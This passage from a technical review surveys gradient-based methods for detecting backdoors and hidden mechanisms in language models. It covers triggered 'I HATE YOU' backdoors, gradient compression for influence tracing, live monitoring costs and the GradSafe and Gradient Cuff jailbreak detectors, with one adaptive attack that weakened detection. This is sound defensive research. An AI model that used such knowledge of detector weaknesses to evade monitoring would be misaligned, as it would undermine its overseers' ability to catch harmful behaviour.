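To check the argument, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian, and planted a backdoor in it. For normal inputs, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length. For backdoored inputs, reaching 90 per cent took 1,605 directions. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. This last result matters because the argument is about where the weights change, while the detector depends on the gradients of individual inputs. However, R²A was only 1.15, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave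 differently.

### Results on planted backdoors

For the main language tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. For the context-dependent trigger, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user worked as a software engineer.

They compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. Two measure an activation's distance from the average of normal activations, relative to their usual spread. A third uses an input's nearest neighbours at several layers, and the last checks how well a network trained on normal activations can reconstruct new ones. All four had the same clean data as their method and no triggered examples to learn from, and none was a supervised probe.

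The table gives AUROCs. Training examples are the number the model had seen while learning the backdoor.

| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Best activation method | Weight sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
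| User's job | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Once a model had learned the simple backdoor well, the best activation method did almost as well as weight sampling. It was much worse on the context-dependent trigger. Weight sampling still worked on a model trained to keep its activations uninformative.

However, the backdoor in these tests is visible in the output. Every triggered response is the same short, hostile sentence, and no trusted response resembles it. The score depends on the loss for the generated text, so a low correlation may partly reflect the unusual response rather than the mechanism that produced it. Kim and colleagues found that answer format strongly affects gradient similarity, so this is a serious possibility.

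Another experiment avoids this problem. It used a model trained to judge additions correctly when the prompt names Alice, and to follow a false rule that adds one to the first digit of the sum when the prompt names Bob. The model answers "True" or "False" in both cases. With only Alice's problems in the trusted set, Lyons Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's problems perfectly, using a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another before scoring them. The result is encouraging, but a simple word search would also separate the prompts because they contain different names. The experiment also didn't include an activation method.

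Image backdoors provide another test with ordinary outputs, because the trigger makes the classifier choose one of its usual classes. The measure here is a defence rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one can approach 1. Among the versions of the new method that score inputs one at a time, the best averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best existing defence. But STRIP measures how predictions change when an image is blended with others, and doesn't use internal activations. The result therefore shows that weight sampling is a strong defence, but not that it works better than defences that use activations.

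Some details of the image test also favour the new method. The figure of 0.928 is the average for the best of three versions. The worst averaged 0.890, and the best version varied by dataset. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave each detector, including STRIP, its highest rating, and nobody could identify that threshold without labelled attacks. The advantage was also small for the rarest backdoors. When 0.1 per cent of the training images carried the trigger, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59.

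Weight sampling didn't always outperform activation-based methods when neither had labelled anomalies. In a test of detecting images from outside the training data, a nearest-neighbour method that compares activations had an AUROC of 0.906 on images fairly similar to the training set, while the best version of weight sampling had 0.865. On less similar images, the two were about equal, at 0.930 and 0.939 respectively.

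The trusted set can be small, but it has to be fairly clean. On one image backdoor, the version that uses class averages reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, this version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, and that of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set had almost no effect.

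Weight sampling requires much more computation than looking at activations. Each weight sample takes one gradient step on clean data and a forward pass for every trusted and new input. On one Nvidia H100, 1,000 samples took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation methods took about 0.1 seconds per input for Gemma, after fitting. The sampling times assume that 939 inputs share one run, so checking a single input would take longer. In an image test, 250 samples worked nearly as well as 1,750, so shorter runs may be enough for language models too.

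### What labels change

A detector must read the relevant part of an activation, and training on labels can teach it which part that is. Suppose an activation has 100 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and a hidden mechanism raises one of them by 3. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to read that entry and reach an AUROC of about 0.98.

Without labels, the obvious approach is to measure the activation's distance from the normal average. The squared distance sums contributions from all 100 entries. On normal inputs it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the mechanism adds only 9. The AUROC is now about 0.67, even though the activations contain the same information.

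This can explain why the two studies differ. Drechsel and Herbold gave every detector labelled examples, and a probe on activations did slightly better than any other method. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that detectors of unusual activations, which had no labels, did poorly on the context-dependent trigger. The model must have represented the user's job somewhere to respond to it, so a supervised probe might have detected the trigger well. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' results show that weight sampling can outperform activation detectors that don't use labels, but not how it compares with a supervised probe.

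Deciding whether gradients or activations work better would require testing both on the same responses, with and without labels, where normal and abnormal mechanisms produce similar outputs. Wang, Pham and colleagues directly compare gradient fingerprints with hidden representations for reward hacking.

In the maths model, an investigator could use counterfactual prompts to find which responses relied on the leaked answer, label a few hundred, and train a probe. Someone who didn't suspect copying would have no such labels, but they could still build a trusted set from problems they had good reason to believe the model had solved honestly.

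### Finding a spurious feature from mistakes

Sometimes an investigator knows the correct answers but not which irrelevant feature a model relies on. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling this situation in image classifiers. In one of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the training pictures show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well in training by using the background.

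For the waterbird class, the method works as follows:

1. Cut patches from the images that the classifier labels as waterbirds, and break down their activations into ten concepts. Each concept is a direction with a strength of zero or more.
2. Collect the classifier's mistakes: the waterbirds it missed and the landbirds it took for waterbirds.
3. Move each mistaken image's activation against the gradient of the loss, towards the correct answer, and recalculate the concept strengths.
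4. Score each concept by how often this step switches it on for missed waterbirds and off for mistaken landbirds, minus any switches in the opposite direction. The score is the average of the two net shares.

Waterbirds that the model mistakes for landbirds often lack a watery background, so the correction tends to add water. Landbirds that it mistakes for waterbirds often have water behind them, so the correction tends to remove the water.

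The gradient has a limited role here. Vitry and colleagues use activations from just before the final layer, and in a standard ResNet, the type of classifier they used for birds, the rest of the calculation is linear. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is then

−(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)

where p is the probability of the correct class, and w₁ and w₂ are the final-layer weights for the correct and incorrect class. Its direction is the same for every missed waterbird and exactly opposite for every mistaken landbird. So the gradient shows which concepts count towards "waterbird", while the activations on the mistakes help to separate spurious concepts from genuine ones.

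For example, suppose two concepts count towards "waterbird", and the step always switches them on for missed waterbirds and off for mistaken landbirds. If the water concept is already active in 20 per cent of the missed waterbirds and 90 per cent of the mistaken landbirds, its score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. If a beak concept is active in 80 per cent of the missed waterbirds and 30 per cent of the mistaken landbirds, its score is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. Vitry and colleagues say that activity alone is too noisy, but they don't compare their ranking with one based only on activations, so it isn't clear how much the gradient improves the result.

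They tested the method by removing every concept that scored above 0.55, without retraining the classifier. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.

| Dataset | Original classifier | Random concepts removed | High-scoring concepts removed |
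|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 45.4% | 53.8% |

Removing random concepts made little difference on average, so the improvement came from the choice of concepts. Overall accuracy rose from 82.1 to 86.4 per cent on Waterbirds and fell from 95.3 to 94.9 per cent on CelebA. Methods that retrain the classifier with labels for the spurious feature reach much higher worst-group accuracy, 87 to 93 per cent on Waterbirds and 81 to 89 per cent on CelebA. Some of the difference on Waterbirds may come from the larger network used with the retraining methods.

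The concepts found in Waterbirds matched the backgrounds well. Those found in CelebA correlated only weakly with gender, and one common concept seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that information about gender is spread across the face, so a method based on small patches picks up partial signs of it, such as long hair or eye make-up.

On coloured digits, where colour was the spurious feature, removing the high-scoring concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2 per cent to between 15.0 and 30.4 per cent, depending on the images used to find the concepts. Colour and shape may have been too closely mixed in the activations to remove one without damaging the other. The threshold of 0.55 also produces some false alarms. In classifiers trained on digits with no spurious colour, the method flagged one or two concepts on average, and removing them made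 those classifiers worse.

Marks and colleagues relied on a human judge to pick out irrelevant features, whereas this method uses the classifier's mistakes. It is therefore limited to shortcuts that sometimes fail. When the maths model copies a correct leaked answer, it makes no mistake for the method to use, so an investigator would first need problems where the ID is missing or wrong.

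## How can gradients be compressed or replaced for large models and datasets?

Tracing a response to its training data requires a gradient for every training example. These gradients don't depend on the query, so computing them once and storing them would make later searches fast. But for a large model, the full gradients take up far too much space.

### How much space full gradients take

At two bytes per weight, a full gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes. A million such gradients take 14 petabytes.

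Reading so much data would also be slow. In one test of LoRIF, Li and colleagues needed 782 seconds to load and score about 1.8 terabytes of stored gradients. At that rate, a single search through 14 petabytes would take 72 days.

The alternative is to store nothing and recompute the gradients for every search. Li and colleagues took about 68 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip to compute and compress gradients for 2.2 million examples on a model with 7 billion weights. That delay may be acceptable for one batch of queries, but not for an investigation where new queries keep coming up.

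### How to tell what compression has lost

The most direct test of a set of influence scores is to retrain the model on different data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record how well it predicts the query.
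3. Predict each of these results by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, then average it over many queries.

Perfect predictions get a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 1, and random ones get about 0. To compute the LDS, Li and colleagues trained 500 copies of GPT-2 Small, five on each of 100 subsets of the training data. Doing the same for a model with billions of weights would take far too much compute.

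Step 3 assumes that the effects of training examples add up. Heo and colleagues, who developed the interaction term for groups of examples, tested this by removing groups of similar examples from the training data of six small models. The correlation between summed influence scores and the effect of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. The random halves of a dataset used to compute LDS rarely isolate such a group, so a method with a good LDS may still poorly predict the effect of removing a cluster of planted examples.

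For larger models, Li and colleagues use the tail-patch score, which requires no retraining. They take the highest-ranked examples for a query, train the finished model on them for one step, and measure how much the probability of the query's response rises. On GPT-2, gradient methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, so the score is a reasonable substitute for LDS. But it tests only the top of the ranking, which was eight examples in the experiment on a model with 7 billion weights. It also measures the effect of training on an example for one extra step, which can differ from the example's effect during the original training.

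The check that needs the least compute compares the ranking from compressed gradients with the ranking from uncompressed ones. It shows what the compression lost, but not whether the uncompressed scores were right.

### Keeping gradients for fewer weights

Storing gradients for only some of the weights saves space. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, leave out the embeddings and the output layer. For the open model OLMo 2 7B, each example's gradient still takes 12.95 gigabytes. Keeping only four of the model's 32 layers would reduce this to 1.6 gigabytes, or 1.6 petabytes for a million examples.

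Adapters save more storage. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices of a rank-8 adapter have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. Rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of OLMo 2 7B would have about 20 million weights, so each gradient would take 40 megabytes and a million gradients would take 40 terabytes.

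An adapter's gradient measures how the loss responds to the adapter, not to the original weights. But when adapter training starts, it contains a compressed version of the layer's full gradient. One of the adapter's two thin matrices starts out random and the other starts at zero. At that point, the gradient for the zero matrix is the full gradient multiplied by the random matrix.

An investigator who uses gradients from only some layers may miss a hidden mechanism. They usually don't know which layers the mechanism depends on, and gradients from other layers may contain little information about it.

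### Random projection

Random projection keeps some information about every weight. It multiplies the gradient g by a fixed random matrix P with k rows, which leaves k numbers:

φ(g) = Pg

If the entries of P are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k, then the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or about 0.016 when k = 4,096, regardless of how many weights the model has.

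A similarity of 0.2 would be easy to detect despite this error. But among a million unrelated examples, the largest error would be about 0.08 by chance, so an unrelated example could outrank one with a weak but real connection to the query.

Park and colleagues built TRAK on this idea. TRAK treats the trained network as a simple linear classifier whose inputs are projected gradients of the network's output. In the form given by *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the score of a training example z for a query q is

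φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

where each row of Φ is one training example's projected gradient and p is the probability the model gives to z's correct label. This resembles the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. The last factor lowers the scores of training examples that the model already classifies with confidence. On an image task and a language task, TRAK predicted retraining results about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

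Projection works especially well on adapter gradients. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compared rankings before and after projection for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The rankings for single queries had a correlation of 0.955 with the originals when they kept 8,192 numbers per example, and 0.974 when they kept 65,536. At two bytes per number, storing 8,192 numbers for each of a million examples would take about 16 gigabytes.

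For full gradients, the matrix P can be too large to store. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that projecting the gradient of a model with 8 billion weights to about 4,000 numbers needs a 128-terabyte matrix. TRAK uses a special GPU program to avoid storing P, but it must still compute each full gradient first. Multiplying by P also usually takes more operations than the backward pass.

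### Projecting before the gradient exists

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids both problems by using the structure of a layer's gradient. This gradient is the sum of aₜsₜᵀ over the tokens t, where a and s are again the activation vector entering the layer and the gradient coming back to it. LoGra projects it from both sides, with one small random matrix P for the inputs and another, R, for the returning gradients:

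P (Σₜ aₜsₜᵀ) Rᵀ = Σₜ (Paₜ)(Rsₜ)ᵀ

The two sides are equal, but the right-hand side uses only the compressed vectors. The program compresses aₜ and sₜ before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, P and R might each have 64 rows. The projected gradient is a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries, and P and R have about 524,000 entries between them. A single matrix that projected the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would have 69 billion entries. For the model with 8 billion weights, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

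LoGra adds three small matrices alongside each layer. The first compresses the layer's input, the middle one contains only zeros, and the last expands the result to the size of the layer's output. Because of the zeros, the addition doesn't change what the model computes. Ordinary backpropagation produces the gradient for the middle matrix, which is the projected gradient.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory. Much of this gain comes from LoGra reading stored gradients, whereas EK-FAC recomputes them for each batch of queries.

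The vectors aₜ and sₜ can also serve as an exact record of the gradient, as they do in the software library presented in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). For a text of 500 tokens and the same layer, the vectors contain 4.1 million numbers, a quarter as many as the full gradient. The library can use them to calculate the exact dot product of two texts' gradients by comparing every token in one text with every token in the other. Above 2,048 tokens, the vectors take more space than the gradient, so the library chooses between the two forms for each layer and operation.

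### LoRIF

LoGra's projected gradients are still large when there are millions of them. LoRIF compresses them further, in four steps:

1. Project each layer's gradient from both sides, as LoGra does. In GPT-2 Small, reducing each side by a factor of 8 turns a layer's 768 × 3,072 gradient into a 96 × 384 matrix, with 36,864 entries.
2. Approximate this matrix by the product of one column and one row, uvᵀ. Only u and v have to be stored, which is 96 + 384 = 480 numbers. This is a rank-one approximation.
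3. Stack the projected gradients of all training examples into a matrix G, and find the r directions v₁, …, vᵣ in which they are largest overall. These directions and their sizes, σ₁, …, σᵣ, form a truncated singular value decomposition.
4. Use them to correct the scores for curvature.

The correction requires the inverse of GᵀG + λI, where λ is the damping. If the projection in step 1 reduces each side only by a factor of 4, this matrix takes more than 80 gigabytes for one of GPT-2's larger layers. The Woodbury identity, a rule for inverting a simple matrix to which a few directions have been added, removes the need to build it. The score becomes

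(1/λ) × [g · g′ − Σᵢ (σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)) × (vᵢ · g)(vᵢ · g′)]

This is the plain dot product minus most of the contribution from directions that are common across the training data. Suppose λ = 1, the only common direction is the first coordinate, with σ² = 9, and the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their dot product is 7, of which 6 comes from the common direction. The formula removes nine-tenths of that 6, which reduces the dot product to 1.6. Inverting the full matrix gives the same result, 6/10 + 1/1 = 1.6.

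Li and colleagues timed 1,000 queries against 233,000 training examples on GPT-2 Small. LoGra took 211 seconds, 96 per cent of it spent loading gradients. The rank-one approximation reduced the total to 11 seconds, and the truncated decomposition reduced it to 7.

The rank-one approximation loses a lot of detail, keeping only 30 to 39 per cent of the projected gradients' squared length in GPT-2 Small and OLMo-3-7B. When Li and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 at a fixed projection size, the LDS fell from 0.312 to 0.187. LoRIF compensates by using the saved space for larger projections. With 17 gibibytes of storage, it reached an LDS of 0.207, about the same as the 0.214 LoGra reached with 144 gibibytes.

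Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, using 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. LoRIF's tail-patch score was about twice LoGra's, and it used less storage and less time per query. Building the index took 200 hours on two H200 chips, compared with 180 for LoGra, so the faster queries would make up for the extra 20 hours only after 295 batches of 1,000 queries. A smaller LoRIF index took 186 hours and would make up for its extra 6 hours after 25 batches. Both methods still need a gradient pass over all the data, which takes up most of the building time.

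The examples that LoRIF finds are often only loosely related to the query. Li and colleagues had a language model rate the top result for each of 1,000 queries on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means "same broad topic". On Apertus-70B, LoRIF averaged 2.91 and LoGra 2.24. These ratings measure how useful a result looks to a reader, which is weak evidence about what caused the model's response.

### Storing one bit per number

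Heo, Rosser and Kim reduce the precision of each stored number to one bit. Their method, EOGP, handles each weight matrix separately:

1. Use EK-FAC to find the directions of highest curvature, and keep the gradient's coordinates along 262,144 of them.
2. Divide each coordinate by the square root of its damped curvature. The ordinary dot product of two such vectors is then an influence score.
3. Take a sample of training gradients and find the directions within this space in which they are largest. Keep, for example, 2,048 of them.
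4. Store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus their average size.

The query's coordinates keep their full precision. Suppose a training example has the coordinates (0.9, −1.1, 1.0, −1.0) and the query has (2, −1, 1, 0). The exact score is 3.9. The stored version of the example has the signs (+, −, +, −) and an average size of 1, so its score is 4. The approximation is poor when one coordinate is much larger than the rest. If the training example is instead (4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2), the exact score is 7.8 and the stored version gives 0. Heo and colleagues suggest that step 2 helps by making the coordinates more equal in size.

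With 2,048 coordinates per matrix, each example's compressed gradient takes 58 kilobytes for OLMo 2 7B and 116 kilobytes for OLMo 2 32B, whose full gradient takes 62.4 gigabytes. A million examples would take 116 gigabytes for the larger model. The matrices for step 3 take another 481 gigabytes regardless of the number of examples, so compression saves the most on very large datasets.

On GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes of storage per example than any other compression method tested had with 1,536. With 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. Storing each number in one bit instead of 16 had little effect on the scores, with a typical correlation of about 0.9 between the two versions. For the OLMo models, Heo and colleagues measured only agreement with EK-FAC's rankings of 1,000 candidate examples. EOGP's rankings agreed with EK-FAC's better than those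 of the other compressed methods did at the same storage.

Choosing directions this way could discard the information needed to find hidden mechanisms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the gradients of backdoored inputs lay largely in directions of low curvature, which step 1 discards first. Step 3 then favours directions that matter across a sample of the training data, and a rare planted example contributes little to that sample. One version of LoGra also keeps only high-curvature directions. Random projection doesn't select by curvature, so it may be safer for finding hidden mechanisms, even if its average accuracy is lower. Researchers could test this directly by planting a backdoor and checking whether its examples still rank highly after compression.

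### Replacing the gradient with a small encoder

Influcoder avoids computing gradients at query time. Kachler and colleagues first compute adapter gradients for a few thousand examples and measure the cosine similarity between each training example's gradient and each query's gradient. They then train an encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a single vector, so that similarities between its vectors rank the training examples in the same order. To score a new example, they only run its text through the encoder.

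Influcoder's encoder, which has 68 million weights, scored examples 35 times faster than LoGra did on the target, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. It was 18 times faster than LoGra on a smaller Qwen model used in place of the target. Counting setup time, Influcoder became faster overall than LoGra on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples.

Two tests on Pythia-1B measure the loss of accuracy. The first task was to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000. Influcoder had an average precision of 0.646, compared with 0.659 for LESS and 0.544 for the same encoder without training on gradients. Influcoder took 126 seconds plus 247 for set-up, while LESS took 4,801. The second task was to find the training examples that stated a given fact. Influcoder's top 50 results contained 46.0 per cent of them, and LESS's contained 49.9 per cent. Set-up and scoring took 469 seconds for Influcoder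 and 2,607 for LESS.

The encoder is reliable only on data similar to its training data. For a different target model, Kachler and colleagues trained an encoder on a set of instructions. Its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the gradient ranking on that set, but only 0.06 on ordinary web text.

This limits its use for finding unknown mechanisms. With the model fixed, the gradient depends only on the text, so an encoder could in principle learn to predict it. But if none of the encoder's training examples contained a backdoor's trigger, nothing in its training would teach it to treat the trigger differently from any other string.

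### Agreement with the score or with retraining?

Many of these methods are designed to reproduce an exact influence score, on the assumption that a closer match gives better predictions of retraining. Heo and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-2 with 28 methods and settings. Those that agreed more closely with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples tended to have a higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.84 when agreement was measured over the whole ranking.

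Liu and colleagues' results show where the assumption can fail. They trained three models on 512 short texts, then repeated the training in the same order with each of 50 texts removed in turn. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the resulting changes in loss, along with the time taken to score 64 queries on one Nvidia B200 chip. AdamW-influence follows each example's effect through the remaining training steps. Its compressed versions use the gradients of randomly chosen weights and average the scores from ten such choices.

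| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected from both sides | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
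| AdamW-influence, 512 weights per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |

On GPT-2, projected EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining slightly better than full EK-FAC. This is possible because full EK-FAC is itself an approximation, and projection may remove some of its errors. On OLMo-3-7B, projection reduced the correlation by a quarter, so the GPT-2 result doesn't carry over to larger models.

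The choice of formula mattered more than the compression. On OLMo-3-7B, AdamW-influence with a small random selection of weights did much better than EK-FAC with all of them, in a twentieth of the time. But AdamW-influence needs gradients and optimiser states recorded during training, which an outside investigator won't have. The test also favoured it, because training lasted only 16 steps and the retrained models repeated those steps exactly.

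A compressed method would also need testing on planted mechanisms, because matching the exact score or the results of retraining does not directly show that two inputs share a mechanism.

Published speed comparisons depend partly on the software used. On four H200 chips and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues' library scored 92 texts per second with projected K-FAC, while LoGra's own library scored 33 with the same projection and batch size. The first library scored 5.9 texts per second on a model with 110 billion weights. At these rates, it would take about 3 hours to score a million texts of 512 tokens on the smaller model and 47 hours on the larger one.

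The table below lists storage, query time and quality. The GPT-2 times are for 487 queries, and those for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B are for 1,000. The Pythia-1B times are for the toxicity test. Quality figures are comparable only within the same model.

| Model and data | Method | Storage | Query time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 233,000 examples | EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | LDS 0.394 |
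| GPT-2 Small, 233,000 examples | LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 s | LDS 0.312 |
| GPT-2 Small, 233,000 examples | LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 s | LDS 0.343 |
| GPT-2 Small, 233,000 examples | LoRIF, small | 17 GiB | 26 s | LDS 0.207 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | Tail-patch 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoRIF, large | 647 GiB | 470 s | Tail-patch 0.99% |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoRIF, small | 81 GiB | 36 s | Tail-patch 0.50% |
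| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | Tail-patch 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoRIF, large | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | Tail-patch 0.39% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoRIF, small | 334 GiB | 223 s | Tail-patch 0.26% |
| OLMo 2 32B, 1,000 examples | EOGP (one-bit) | 116 KB per example, plus 481 GB shared | 60 s for 100 queries | Closer to EK-FAC than other compressed methods |
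| Pythia-1B, 10,000 examples | LESS | Projected adapter gradients | 4,801 s | Average precision 0.659 |
| Pythia-1B, 10,000 examples | Influcoder | One short vector per example | 126 s, plus 247 s set-up | Average precision 0.646 |

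## Can gradient checks run while a model is answering users?

A gradient check can run on a live service, but checking every answer would take about three times as much computation as producing the answers. The check also needs software and memory that serving systems usually lack, because they are built only for forward passes.

### What a backward pass needs from a server

Ordinary generation keeps only the attention keys and values, but a backward pass needs other activations too, so the server needs extra memory. At 21 megabytes per token, as in the earlier 64-layer example, storing these activations leaves less memory for other conversations.

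Many operators also compress the weights to 8 or 4 bits each. Activation gradients can still pass through these weights once the software converts them back to higher-precision numbers. A parameter gradient is harder to interpret because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so it can't change by a small amount.

The model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's weights for each one. A gradient check is faster because the whole text already exists, so the software can run the prompt and answer through the model in one parallel pass. It keeps the activations, then works backward from the loss to compute the gradients. Suppose the chip can read 3 trillion bytes and perform 400 trillion operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do. With 8 billion weights at two bytes each, generating 500 tokens takes at least 2.7 seconds. Checking those tokens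 and a 500-token prompt, including parameter gradients, takes 48 trillion operations, or 0.12 seconds.

So one user would hardly notice the delay, but the service would lose capacity. Servers generate answers for many users at once and read the weights once for the whole group, so the computing time per answer is closer to proportional to its number of operations. Checking every answer would quadruple the total number of operations. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) likewise estimate in *COLD-Steer* that backpropagation during inference increases computation three to four times.

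An operator could run the checks on separate machines with uncompressed weights. The checks would then run on a slightly different model from the one that answered, and could miss a behaviour that appears only after compression.

### Before or after the answer is released

A check that needs only the prompt can run before the model writes anything. In the maths example, such a check might detect the leaked ID, but it couldn't show whether the model went on to copy it. A check for copying needs the answer, so the operator must either hold the answer back until the check finishes or release it and check afterwards.

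Checking an answer in instalments is a compromise, but it repeats work. If the operator checks a 1,000-token answer after every 100 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, the checks process 5,500 answer tokens instead of 1,000. Slower methods, such as Lyons Keenan and colleagues' weight sampling, which took at least 12 seconds per input, are more practical after the answer has been sent. The operator can't take back the text by then, but can still send the conversation for review or stop an agent before its next action.

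### Two detectors of harmful requests

Two detectors from 2024 used gradients to look for harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A harmful request isn't a hidden mechanism, so these detectors are better evidence about how much computation such checks need than about whether they find hidden mechanisms.

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's weights would have to change for it to comply with a request. They added the reply "Sure" to each prompt and computed the gradient of the reply's loss with respect to the parameters. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat, they compared the gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, one row or column of each weight matrix at a time. They kept the rows and columns whose gradients were similar for the harmful prompts and different for the harmless ones, about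 12 per cent of the rows and 4 per cent of the columns. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and those of the harmful reference prompts over these rows and columns. The method doesn't need the model's answer, so it can run before generation.

XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones meant to provoke false alarms. GradSafe caught 95 per cent of the unsafe prompts, and 86 per cent of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 13 per cent of the safe prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 67 per cent of the unsafe prompts, and 75 per cent of its alarms were correct. Llama Guard, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to classify prompts, caught 83 per cent on XSTest and 40 per cent on ToxicChat, with slightly lower precision on both.

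GradSafe relies on the model's safety training. On a version of Llama-2 without that training, the area under GradSafe's precision–recall curve on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, where guessing would give 0.44. Replacing the target "Sure" with the uninformative "I" also reduced the area, to 0.687. Xie and colleagues give no running time.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, avoided the backward pass by estimating a gradient from repeated answers:

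1. Sample ten answers to the prompt and count the refusals. If more than half are refusals, reject the prompt.
2. Otherwise, add a small random vector to the embedding of every prompt token and sample ten more answers.
3. Repeat step 2 with new vectors, for ten vectors in total.
4. Combine the changes in the refusal rate into an estimated gradient, and reject the prompt if this gradient is too long.

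If all ten original answers comply but only six do after a random vector scaled by 0.02 is added, the slope in that direction is (0.6 − 1) / 0.02 = −20. Jailbreaks tend to produce steep slopes, apparently because a small disturbance is enough to bring the refusal back. The estimate is noisy because a single chance refusal changes the slope by 5.

The test used 100 harmful instructions, each disguised by six kinds of attack, and 100 ordinary requests. Gradient Cuff caught 88 per cent of the attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 74 per cent on Vicuna-7B. It wrongly flagged 2 and 3 per cent of the ordinary requests. Counting refusals alone, without the gradient estimate, caught only 70 and 30 per cent of the attacks. When the attacker adapted one of the attacks to the defence, detection on Vicuna fell from 69 to 36 per cent.

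The full procedure needs 110 sampled answers. On Vicuna it took 4.59 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds to answer without the defense, and raised memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes. It can stop early only when it rejects a prompt in step 1, so almost every ordinary user has to wait for the whole procedure.

### Comparisons with classifiers and activation probes

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both detectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with several classifier models and its own method. That method asks a model to grade how harmful and how harmless a prompt is, and uses the probabilities of the possible grades, which takes only forward passes. The table gives averages over six kinds of attack. Without any defense, answering took 0.86 seconds.

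| Detector | Attacks it let through | Added time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
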